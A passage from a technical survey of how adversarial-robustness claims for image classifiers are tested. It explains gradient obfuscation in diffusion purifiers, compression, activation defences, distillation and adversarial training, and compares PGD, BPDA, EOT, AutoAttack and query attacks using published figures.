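PGD was the weaker attack with adjoint gradients but by far the stronger with surrogate gradients. Changing the gradients alone lowered accuracy under PGD by 27.5 points. The surrogate is also an approximation, but *ADBM* (2024) reports almost the same accuracy, 45.83%, with full gradients. Its attack used checkpointing, which saves memory by storing a few intermediate results and recomputing the rest.

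BPDA performed badly against diffusion purifiers. In Lee and Kim's tests, DiffPure kept 81.45% accuracy under it. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) suggests this is because BPDA with the identity assumes that a defence returns something close to its input. JPEG and simple filters do this, but diffusion purifiers substantially change even clean images.

Designers who test with a weak attack can also misjudge their own improvements. GDMP, another diffusion purifier, uses guidance to keep the image similar to the input during denoising. Under BPDA, one form of guidance barely changed accuracy, which was 74% with it and 75% without. Under PGD with surrogate gradients, the same guidance reduced accuracy from 38% to 7%.

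Some programs meant to compute full gradients contained errors. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found one that rounded the time steps differently in the forward and backward passes, and others that ignored the gradient through guidance. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) had already reported that DiffPure and GDMP did worse than originally claimed when PGD used gradients of the whole system. When Kassis and colleagues repeated that test with corrected gradients, DiffPure's accuracy fell another 25 points, to 31%.

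The method of counting changed as well. Most earlier tests purified the final attacked image once. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, objected that this understates the risk when an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. They also argued that averaging gradients over all purifications can mislead an attack, and designed one that concentrates on the vulnerable ones. Kassis and colleagues compared several attacks on DiffPure, with a larger classifier and 256 images. They counted an image as correct either if all ten purifications gave the right label or if the majority did:

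| Attack on DiffPure | All ten right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% |
| DiffHammer, original gradients | 22.66% | not measured |
| DiffHammer, corrected gradients | 10.16% | 38.28% |
| AutoAttack, corrected gradients | 17.19% | 39.45% |

The middle two rows show that the gradients alone make a difference of about 12 points. The columns differ because they use different counting rules, so the gap between 17% and Lee and Kim's 47% does not show that the attack improved. With corrected gradients, DiffHammer's advantage over AutoAttack is three images in the majority column. The advantage is larger in the first column, where Kassis and colleagues attribute it to chance, but it disappears on GDMP. For DiffPure, correct gradients seem to have mattered more than a specialised attack.

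Kassis and colleagues also explain why a purifier trained on natural images can fail. The denoiser is itself a neural network with exploitable errors, and an attacker who computes gradients through it can steer the denoising towards an image that the classifier misclassifies.

Their last attack replaced the ℓ∞ budget with a measure of visual similarity and spread smooth, low-frequency changes over neighbouring pixels. DiffPure's accuracy fell to 3% on CIFAR-10, even with a majority vote over 128 purifications, and to 0% on ImageNet. These figures are evidence that the defence fails against changes people would hardly notice, but they are not comparable with scores at 8/255 because the attacker was allowed different changes.

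The largest correction was to MimicDiffusion, which generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Its designers reported 92.67% robust accuracy. According to Kassis and colleagues, the original test did not compute meaningful gradients because it omitted the path through the guidance, which is the only path from the input to the loss. With that path restored, accuracy was 25.78% by majority vote.

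Papers on newer purifiers still report both kinds of test. *NADD* (2026) uses PGD with EOT (20 draws), and also BPDA with EOT for comparison with earlier purifiers. Given DiffPure's history, the PGD result is more informative if the gradients are correct.

### Purification by realistic compression

A learned compression model is a neural network that stores an image in few bits and reconstructs it. Some models are trained only to keep the reconstruction close to the original, while others are also trained to make it look like a natural photograph, for example by inventing plausible leaves where foliage was lost. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds on ImageNet in *Keep It Real* and found that the realistic ones were harder to attack.

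Their attacks included PGD through the full defence, BPDA with the identity, BPDA with a trained imitation of the compressor, and an attack on the quality of the reconstruction. The compressors are deterministic, so EOT was unnecessary. Using several attacks showed that one compressor, Hyperprior, only appeared to make the classifier robust. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, a ResNet-50 defended with Hyperprior kept 79% accuracy under PGD but 1% when the attack used the trained imitation. Replacing Hyperprior's gradients with random numbers hardly changed the PGD result, which confirms that those gradients were useless to the attack.

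CRDR, a model with adjustable realism, behaved differently. PGD with its true gradients was the strongest of the general attacks at 4/255, so the defence was not simply hiding them. At the high setting, an attack that borrowed gradients from other realism settings lowered accuracy by only another point or so, to 34.5%. Räber and colleagues then increased the number of PGD steps, on 5,000 images:

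| PGD steps, budget 4/255 | CRDR, low realism | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.1% | 62.0% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% |

Some of the advantage comes from clean accuracy, which is 16 points higher with high realism. But after 400 steps the realistic version keeps 31% of its clean accuracy, compared with 17% for the other version, so realism appears to help against these attacks. Accuracy has also nearly levelled off by then, falling less than a point between 200 and 400 steps.

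The realistic version's absolute accuracy is much less impressive. The study's main comparison used ten attack steps, which left that version's accuracy nearly twice as high as 400 steps did. At 8/255, its accuracy after 400 steps was only 6.5%. At 16/255, attacks using the trained imitation sometimes worked better than attacks using the true gradients, which suggests that the true gradients become less reliable for larger changes. The study tested MRIC, another compressor with adjustable realism, only against PGD and a variant of it, and left out diffusion-based compression because of the computation it requires. Räber and colleagues call for stronger attacks on realistic models.

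Speed is a practical reason to study compressors. Räber and colleagues report that Lee and Kim's improved diffusion purifier takes over an hour to process 100 images on one graphics card, while CRDR takes 1.5 seconds, so testers can run hundreds of attack steps on CRDR. Räber and colleagues also point out that Lee and Kim tested their purifier only with the attack that had defeated DiffPure. In a small test at 8/255, Räber and colleagues reduced the purifier's accuracy to around 20%. Lee and Kim had reported 42% on ImageNet at 4/255.

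### Adding a purifier to a robust classifier

Because a purifier leaves the classifier unchanged, it can be placed in front of an adversarially trained network. Nie and colleagues, using AutoAttack and adjoint gradients, reported that this improved on either defence alone. But Lee and Kim, using PGD and EOT, found that adding a diffusion purifier lowered the robust accuracy of one adversarially trained network from 69.0% to 58.2%, and of another from 55.3% to 54.0%. Athalye and colleagues had earlier found that PixelDefend added nothing to adversarial training. When Räber and colleagues placed CRDR in front of eleven leading models from *RobustBench*, accuracy fell for all eleven.

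## How do defences in the hidden layers and at the output work, and which attacks test them?

Backpropagation carries the loss gradient from the logits z back to the image by multiplying it by one matrix of derivatives per layer. For a network with d layers,

∇ₓL = J₁ᵀ · J₂ᵀ · … · J_dᵀ · ∇_zL

An input defence adds a matrix at the front of this product, and attackers can often replace that matrix with the identity. A defence in the hidden layers changes the matrices in the middle, sometimes all of them. A defence at the output changes ∇_zL, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, and if that gradient is zero, the whole product is zero.

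### k-winners-take-all

Most image classifiers use the ReLU activation function, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, replaced it with a function that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero.

Suppose a layer produces 3.00, 2.01, 2.00 and 0.50, and k is 2. The function keeps 3.00 and 2.01. If a tiny change to the image raises the third value to 2.02, the function keeps it instead of 2.01. The next layer then receives an input of about 2 from a different neuron, with different weights, so its output jumps. That jump can change the winners in later layers too. Between jumps the network has an ordinary gradient, but that gradient describes the network only in a tiny region around the image.

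Xiao and colleagues argued that BPDA would fail against their defence because the errors of any smooth substitute would build up from layer to layer. They reported 13.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 with ordinary training, and 50.0% with adversarial training.

When Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD on these networks for 400 steps instead of 40, the loss jumped about and did not reliably rise. They smoothed out the jumps by estimating, at each step, the average gradient around the image from 20,000 random perturbations. This is much like EOT, except that the attacker supplies the randomness. After 100 steps of this attack, accuracy was 0% with ordinary training and 0.16% with adversarial training. The attack needs about two million evaluations per image, so a tester with little computing power could easily miss the weakness.

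The new activation function made adversarial training worse. Tramèr and colleagues explain that, in general, a network won't learn to resist stronger attacks if the attack used in training doesn't reliably find adversarial examples.

The original black-box test was also weak. It reused attacks made against an independently trained copy of the network, and according to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time. Such a test can hardly disprove a claim of 50% accuracy. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) used a black-box attack adapted to the defence and found that the defended network was about as accurate as an undefended one, or slightly less accurate, in almost all cases.

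### Random activation pruning

Stochastic activation pruning randomly sets some of a layer's activations to zero each time the network runs. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, took the idea from game theory, where the best strategy against an opponent is often a random one. The method can be applied to a trained network without retraining.

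For each layer, the program makes r random draws with replacement, and the chance of drawing activation hⱼ is proportional to its size:

pⱼ = |hⱼ| / (|h₁| + … + |hₘ|)

Activation j survives if at least one of r draws picks it. If each draw picks it with probability pⱼ, it survives with probability qⱼ = 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ. The defence divides each surviving activation by qⱼ, so each activation keeps its original value on average. With activations of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and four draws that each pick an activation with probability proportional to its size, the 4 survives 87% of the time and the 1 survives 34% of the time. When the 1 survives, the division raises it to 2.9.

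The gradient from one run reflects only the activations kept in that run. Athalye and colleagues pointed out that the designers had tested their defence with a single gradient step. Their own attack used EOT with ten runs per step, and they reported 0% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031.

That result rested on a mistake. Dhillon and Carlini (2020) explain in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that the original defence averages its output over many runs, but the re-implementation did not. To keep clean accuracy at about 83% without averaging, the re-implementation had to use twice as many draws as the designers prescribed, so it pruned less. Against the correct version, with outputs averaged over 100 runs, the same attack mostly failed. Even after 10,000 steps, it produced the label the attacker wanted on fewer than half of the images.

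But the defence was still weak. Adversarial examples made on the undefended network fooled the defended one 70% of the time, which suggested that the undefended network's gradients would work better for the attack. Dhillon and Carlini then used BPDA, with pruning in the forward pass but not the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 0.1%. They warn that BPDA often makes an attack less effective because it uses an incorrect gradient. A tester should therefore try both methods and count an image as robust only if both fail.

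### Filters inside the network

Feature denoising smooths the features between layers. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018), it works best with non-local means, which replaces the features at each position with a weighted average of those at other positions, giving more weight to similar features. Gradients pass through this averaging, so an attacker can run PGD on the whole network without replacing the denoising step.

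*Defense against adversarial attacks on deep convolutional neural networks through nonlocal denoising* (2022) cites 55.7% accuracy for the method on ImageNet under white-box attack, compared with 27.9% for an earlier method. The method includes adversarial training, which may account for part of the gain.

BlurNet, by Raju and Lipasti (2019), filters features to protect a traffic-sign classifier against stickers on stop signs. A sticker produces a sharp spike in the first layer's feature maps, the grids of numbers that record where in the image each feature occurs. BlurNet blurs these maps to flatten the spike. Raju and Lipasti first tested it with sticker attacks created against the undefended network, using 40 images of stop signs. Blurring the image lowered the attack's success rate from 90% to 67.5%, and blurring the feature maps with a filter of the same size lowered it to 17.5%. The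 feature filter also reduced accuracy on clean signs from 100% to 87.5%.

To recover some of that accuracy, Raju and Lipasti trained networks to produce smooth feature maps by themselves. Under a white-box sticker attack, the best version, trained with a Tikhonov regularisation penalty, limited the attacker to 10% success for the most vulnerable target label. A version with a total variation penalty, which discourages differences between neighbouring values, allowed 17.5%. They then adapted the attack to each version. The Tikhonov version's robustness dropped by 30%, while success against the total variation version rose only to 20%, making the total variation version the more robust of the two under the stronger attack.

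Ordinary PGD at 8/255 broke every version of BlurNet. The defence relies on the change being local, as it is when a sticker covers one region of the sign, but PGD can change every pixel. The result is consistent with the claim about stickers but limits the claim to them.

### Distillation and saturated logits

For cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the logits is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the label vector, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For the cat picture with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the gradient is −0.335, 0.245 and 0.090. To raise the loss, the attacker lowers the "cat" logit and raises the other two.

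With two classes and a margin of 5, meaning that the correct logit is 5 higher than the other, the probabilities are 0.9933 and 0.0067. The gradient at the logits is −0.0067 and 0.0067. PGD in ℓ∞ still works with such small values because it uses only the sign of the image gradient.

Multiplying all logits by 100 raises the margin from 5 to 500 but does not change any image's label, because the order of the logits stays the same. The wrong class now has a probability of about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores 0 for the wrong class and exactly 1 for the right one. Both entries of the gradient are then 0, and PGD stays where it started. The network seems perfectly robust, although the same adversarial examples exist as before.

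Defensive distillation has a similar effect. During training, the softmax divides the logits by a constant called the temperature, which was 100 in experiments described in *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022). The network learns to produce larger logits to make up for the division. After training, the temperature is set back to 1, but the logits stay large. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) presents smaller gradients as a way to make the output vary less around each input, but scaling the logits can shrink the gradients without moving any boundary between classes.

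In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) shrank the inputs to the softmax and made two other minor changes to a standard attack. The modified attack made a distilled network output the label they chose on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), which shares authors with the original defence paper, accepts that the defence destroys gradients that attacks need "instead of reducing the model's error".

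### A loss that ignores scale

A tester who suspects saturation can divide the logits by a constant before computing the loss. Croce and Hein (2020) tried this in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* on a defended CIFAR-10 network where almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and PGD became much more effective. The right constant differs between networks, so they also designed a loss that doesn't need one.

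Their starting point is the margin, z_y − max z_i, where z_y is the correct logit and the maximum covers all other classes. Its negative is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong, which makes it a natural loss for an attacker. But it still grows with the scale of the logits. To cancel the scale, we can divide by another difference between logits. The largest minus the second largest would not work, because for a correctly classified image this equals the margin and the loss would always be −1. Croce and Hein use the largest minus the third largest, written z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎. The result is the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

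DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Multiplying every logit by a positive number a leaves their order unchanged, so

−(a·z_y − a·max z_i) / (a·z₍₁₎ − a·z₍₃₎) = −a(z_y − max z_i) / a(z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎) = DLR

Multiplying every logit by the same positive constant changes neither the loss for an image nor its gradient. Adding a constant to every logit has no effect either, since it cancels in both differences. For the cat picture, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the loss is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. With logits of 200, 100 and 0, it is still −0.5. For the altered picture, with logits of 1.2, 1.5 and 0, the loss is positive, at +0.2, because the classifier now chooses "dog".

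A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size reduced average accuracy across 43 defended networks to 54.0% with the cross-entropy loss and 48.5% with the DLR loss.

Rescaling the logits is not enough to break some output defences. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a network that compares an image's features with a fixed centre for each class and picks the class with the nearest centre. Its largest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200, much like a distilled network's. Dividing the logits by a constant lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. When the attack instead moved the features towards the centre of each wrong class, accuracy fell below 0.5%.

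### Zero gradients without a defence

Saturation can also happen by accident. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers without any defence to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. One of them, a ResNet-20, gave a gradient of exactly zero at the first PGD step for all 1,000 test images.

The task is easy, so the networks become extremely confident. For one image, the two logits were 49.2 and −48.6. The probability of the wrong class should have been about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, which is too small for 32-bit arithmetic to store at full precision. The computer rounded it to 0, so the gradient was also zero. The gradient was not zero for a similar-looking image with logits of 18.5 and −18.1.

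A classifier with two classes has no third-largest logit, so Mahmood and colleagues kept only the numerator of the DLR loss. This simplified loss is the negative margin, which depends on the scale of the logits. It still worked because it bypasses the softmax, where the underflow happens. The table shows the accuracy of two ResNet-20 networks on images they classified correctly before the attack. One network learned only from clearly blank or filled bubbles, and the other also learned from ambiguous marks.

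| ℓ∞ budget | Clear marks, cross-entropy | Clear marks, modified DLR | Ambiguous marks too, cross-entropy | Ambiguous marks too, modified DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 100% | 100% | 16.8% | 0% |
| 16/255 | 100% | 99.5% | 64.7% | 0% |
| 64/255 | 100% | 50.0% | 64.5% | 0% |
| 255/255 | 100% | 0% | 64.4% | 0% |

The cross-entropy columns contain two signs that the attack has failed. At a budget of 255/255 the attacker can replace the whole image, so no classifier should keep any accuracy. Accuracy also rises from 16.8% to 64.7% as the budget grows, although a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows. But a zero gradient doesn't always hide a weakness at small budgets, since the network trained on clear marks kept 100% accuracy at 4/255 even under the modified loss.

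### Error-correcting codes and logit pairing

An error-correcting output code gives each class a string of bits, and the network predicts each bit separately. Suppose "cat" is 00000, "dog" is 11100 and "frog" is 00111. If an attack on a cat image flips one bit and produces 01000, "cat" is still the nearest code, so the classifier still labels the image correctly. The attacker has to flip at least two bits to change the label.

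One such defence had a reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 57% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 and nearly 40% at 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image grey. Tramèr and colleagues took the result at 0.5 as a sign of broken gradients and found the cause in the code. The program squeezed each bit's score into the range from 0 to 1, took a logarithm, applied a softmax and took another logarithm, a numerically unstable sequence. They removed the unnecessary steps and used a margin loss, which lowered accuracy at 0.031 to below 20%. It fell below 5% when they also targeted each wrong class in turn, used five random starts and counted a success at any step of the attack.

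In *Beware the Black-Box*, a classifier defended with an error-correcting code did worse on CIFAR-10 than an undefended one against all but the weakest black-box attacker. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, the defence gained 6.8 percentage points on average.

Logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two images during training. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) proposes a clean version, which pairs unaltered images, and an adversarial version, which pairs an image with its attacked copy. A related method, logit squeezing, penalises large logits, so its effect is roughly the opposite of distillation's.

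*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) reports that clean logit pairing and logit squeezing only make it harder for PGD to find adversarial examples. Adversarial logit pairing may add some real robustness, especially when combined with adversarial training, but much less than its designers claimed. The results depended heavily on PGD's settings, so testers should vary the step size and the number of steps and restarts.

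Another output defence repairs the logits after an attack. In *Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to recover the original label from attacked logits, and it succeeded for 75.4% of ImageNet pictures attacked with PGD. The attack targeted only the classifier. Because the correcting network is differentiable, a white-box attacker can treat it as two extra layers of the classifier and run PGD through both networks.

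### Scores altered to mislead query attacks

Some output defences protect only against score-based attacks, which rely on the probabilities a model returns. An attacker can estimate a gradient by raising and lowering one colour value by a small amount h and comparing the losses:

gᵢ = (L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

Here eᵢ is 1 for colour value i and 0 for the others. A full estimate for a CIFAR-10 image takes 6,144 queries, so practical attacks test random directions instead. The Square attack changes a random square of the image and keeps the change if the loss moves in the direction the attacker wants.

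Khan, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization*, added random noise to the returned probabilities. A small step in one colour value barely changes the loss, so even slight noise can hide the difference. Attackers can average repeated answers, as in EOT, but each repeat uses another query. In the paper's tests, the defence still reduced the success of a query attack that used averaging, but a white-box attacker overcame it by averaging only a few samples.

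Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, replace the noise with a calculated distortion.

1. Compute the class probabilities and the gradient that an attacker would like to know, which shows how the lead of the top class over the runner-up changes with the image.
2. Search for altered probabilities that would lead the attacker to infer a gradient pointing as far as possible from the true one. The absolute changes to the probabilities may add up to at most 0.5.
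3. If the top class has changed, restore it.
4. Return the altered probabilities.

The table shows attack success rates on a CIFAR-10 network with at most 1,000 queries per image. Random logit scaling is an earlier defence that multiplies the logits by a new random number for each query.

| Attack | No defence | Random logit scaling | Gradient confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, ℓ∞ | 99.4% | 47.3% | 30.7% |
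| Square, ℓ2 | 87.8% | 12.8% | 4.2% |
| Bandit, ℓ∞ | 98.0% | 25.1% | 28.1% |
| BruSLe, ℓ0 | 79.8% | 51.8% | 38.6% |

The ℓ∞ Square attacks that succeeded against gradient confusion needed 11 queries on average, compared with 112 on the undefended network. This suggests that the attack either succeeds almost immediately or gets stuck.

Javeri and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks on an ImageNet network. One used EOT to average ten answers, but gradient confusion isn't random, so the answers are identical and averaging them only wastes queries. The other reversed direction when it stopped making progress. The two attacks succeeded on 24.0% and 30.1% of images respectively, while the ordinary ℓ∞ Square attack had succeeded on 33.8% on the same network, so the adaptations may not have made the attack any stronger. A decision-based attack would be a more demanding test because altered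 scores cannot affect it.

Gradient confusion always returns the same top label as the undefended network, so every adversarial example for that network still works and true robust accuracy does not change. The Square attack found adversarial examples for 99.4% of the CIFAR-10 images on the undefended network, so at most 0.6% of the images can be robust at that budget, with or without the defence. An attacker who obtains the weights can compute these examples directly.

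Ranking these defences by measured robust accuracy would hide differences in the attacks used to test them. Gradient confusion withstood the ℓ∞ Square attack on 69.3% of images, whereas Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 45.8% accuracy under white-box PGD at a smaller budget. The 69.3% is how often an attacker fails with 1,000 queries and no access to the weights, which is useful to know for a service that keeps its model secret. Adversarial training is meant to reduce the number of images that have any adversarial example, so its designers have to test it against attackers who know the weights.

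## How do defences in the training objective work, and how much of a gain comes from the method?

An adversarially trained network is easier to test than a purifier, because adversarial training changes only the weights and usually leaves the gradients usable. Explaining why one adversarially trained network does better than another is harder, because the two may differ in size, training data and stopping point as well as in loss.

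### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

min over θ of E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with the maximum over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation is the training. In practice, the program alternates between them:

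1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Attack each image with PGD. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on the 0–255 scale.
3. Update the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images.
4. Go on to the next batch and attack the updated network.

Each of the seven attack steps adds a forward and backward pass, so an update takes about eight times as much computation as in ordinary training.

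If step 2 always found the true maximum, a very low loss would guarantee that no permitted change causes an error. PGD may miss the maximum, so Mądry and colleagues checked how much its results vary by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at points far apart but with very similar losses and no outliers. They conjectured that a network trained to resist PGD will resist any attack that relies only on gradients, but acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss might still exist.

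Adversarial training can fail if the network is too small. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some learned to give every image the same label, although ordinary training of the same networks succeeded.

### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

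Natural error is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that are close enough to a class boundary for an attacker to push them across. The main CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES had 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% accuracy under 20-step PGD, so its measured robust error of 43.39% consisted of 15.08% natural error and 28.31% boundary error.

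Their method, TRADES, has one term for each part:

TRADES loss = CE(p(x), y) + β · max KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ))

CE is the cross-entropy and p(x) is the list of class probabilities for image x. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities move under attack:

KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)) = Σᵢ pᵢ(x) · ln(pᵢ(x) / pᵢ(x + δ))

The first term rewards correct labels on clean images. The second penalises any change in the output, whether or not the original label was right. Because the second term doesn't use the label, it also works on unlabelled images.

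For the cat picture from earlier, the probabilities were 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 before the attack and 0.377, 0.509 and 0.114 after it. The cross-entropy on the clean picture is 0.41, and the divergence between the two sets of probabilities is 0.18. With β = 6, the TRADES loss is 0.41 + 6 × 0.18, or about 1.5.

The weight β (Zhang and colleagues write it as 1/λ) controls the balance between clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with a fairly small network, raising β from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 44.7% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 87.0% to 81.7%.

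### MART

Some training images are misclassified even before an attack. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, tested how much these images matter. They took a network that misclassified 13% of its training images and retrained it without attacking those images. Robust accuracy dropped sharply, but it changed little when they instead left an equal number of correctly classified images unattacked.

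Their method, MART, therefore gives misclassified images more weight:

MART loss = BCE(p(x + δ), y) + λ · (1 − p_y(x)) · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ))

BCE(p(x + δ), y) = −ln p_y(x + δ) − ln(1 − max pᵢ(x + δ)), with the maximum over the wrong classes

The first part of BCE is the ordinary cross-entropy on the attacked image. The second part grows as the most likely wrong class gains probability, which encourages a wide margin. The factor 1 − p_y(x) gives the divergence more weight when the network assigns the correct class a lower probability on the clean image. This factor is 0.33 for the cat picture, but would be 0.01 if the network gave "cat" a probability of 0.99.

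Wang and colleagues compared the three methods on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. They used a WideResNet-34-10, which has 34 layers and is ten times as wide as the basic design.

| Method | PGD, best checkpoint | PGD, last checkpoint | Margin loss, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 52.7% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| TRADES | 56.4% | 53.2% | 52.0% |
| MART | 58.6% | 57.4% | 54.6% |

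The ranking is the same in every column, but the gaps vary. TRADES leads plain adversarial training by 3.7 points under PGD with cross-entropy, but by only 1.3 points when the attack uses Carlini and Wagner's margin loss.

### When the gradients mislead

Like a network trained on a single-step attack, one trained on PGD can distort its gradients instead of becoming robust, but this is harder because PGD recomputes the gradient at every step. Croce and Hein attacked many published networks with the same four attacks. Three of their CIFAR-10 results, at budgets of about 8/255, show what to look for:

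| Network | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, targeted DLR | Square (black-box) | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.8% | 44.3% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| TRADES | 55.3% | 53.1% | 59.4% | 53.1% |
| Zhang and Xu | 71.4% | 37.5% | 66.9% | 36.5% |

For the first two networks, the gradient attacks give similar accuracies and the black-box attack is weaker, as expected, since it has less information. The third network was trained with another variant of adversarial training and has a reported robust accuracy of 68.7%. Its cross-entropy gradients were of little use for finding adversarial examples, and changing the attack's loss lowered accuracy by 34 points. Even adversarially trained networks therefore need to be tested with more than one attack loss.

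TRADES itself can also go wrong. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100, which has the same image size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. Two runs with identical settings and different random seeds gave these results:

| | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular run | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
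| Unstable run | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

In the unstable run, a black-box attack was much stronger than PGD, which is a sign of obfuscated gradients. The network with the higher PGD score had half the other's robust accuracy under AutoAttack, so choosing between them by PGD score would have selected the less robust one.

Li and colleagues then trained ten networks for each of several settings. They counted a run as unstable if accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square. With a learning rate of 0.1, the number of unstable runs out of ten was:

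| β | Batches of 128 images | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

They suggest that the divergence term is responsible, because it pairs the outputs for clean and attacked images much as logit pairing does. In one unstable run, the network at times classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones, so the training attack was making the images easier to classify. Some runs recovered by themselves. The instability was rare at β = 6, the value used to train the TRADES network that Croce and Hein tested.

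Gradient attacks can also work for one norm and fail for another. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) reports that they work well in ℓ∞ on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which was trained on ℓ∞ attacks. In ℓ1 and ℓ2, the network's loss resembles a step function, and gradient-free attacks find adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.

### Early stopping and other training settings

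Zhang and colleagues reported 56.6% accuracy for TRADES under 20-step PGD, almost ten points above the 47.0% they reported for Mądry and colleagues' network. Rice, Wong and Kolter showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) that plain adversarial training could match TRADES if training stopped at the right time.

When Rice and colleagues ran plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% soon after the first cut in the learning rate. It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They call this robust overfitting. In their reproduction of TRADES, robust accuracy also fell, from 55.9% to 49.4%. Under the same version of PGD, the published TRADES network kept 55.0% accuracy, and their best checkpoint from plain adversarial training kept 56.8%.

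Choosing the best checkpoint by its test score slightly overstates its accuracy, because the test images influenced the choice. Rice and colleagues avoided this by setting aside 1,000 training images to select the checkpoint. With a smaller network, the checkpoint selected this way had 53.1% accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best there, so the bias was small in this case.

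This result also suggests that a weak baseline could account for much of MART's apparent gain. Wang and colleagues' best checkpoint with plain adversarial training had 52.7% accuracy under PGD, about four points below Rice and colleagues' network. MART's 58.6% is about six points above Wang and colleagues' baseline but less than two above Rice and colleagues' network. The comparison between the two papers is only rough, since their networks and attacks were not identical.

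Early stopping doesn't explain all the differences in results. Pang and colleagues point out in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* that the TRADES code already stopped early, and that Rice and colleagues' networks did better than Mądry and colleagues' even without early stopping. They therefore compared the code and found several differences that papers seldom discuss. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update, was 0.0002 in TRADES and 0.0005 in Rice and colleagues' code. TRADES began its training attack close to the image, while Rice and colleagues began at a random point anywhere within the budget. The programs also differed in how they handled batch normalisation, which rescales features inside the network, during the attack.

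### Extra data, larger networks and longer training

Rice and colleagues tried several standard remedies for overfitting, and only adding unlabelled data clearly improved on early stopping. They added 500,000 unlabelled images, which an ordinary classifier labelled, and the best robust accuracy rose from 53.3% to 59.8%.

Later work used more images, many of them synthetic. The CIFAR-100 ranking on RobustBench includes three pairs of networks that each differ mainly in one respect. The first pair comes from Gowal and colleagues' *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training* (2020), and the second from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023). The third pairs the smaller network from the second with one from *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2024). All figures are accuracies under AutoAttack.

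| What changed | What stayed the same | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional training images | WideResNet-70-16 | 30.0% | 36.9% |
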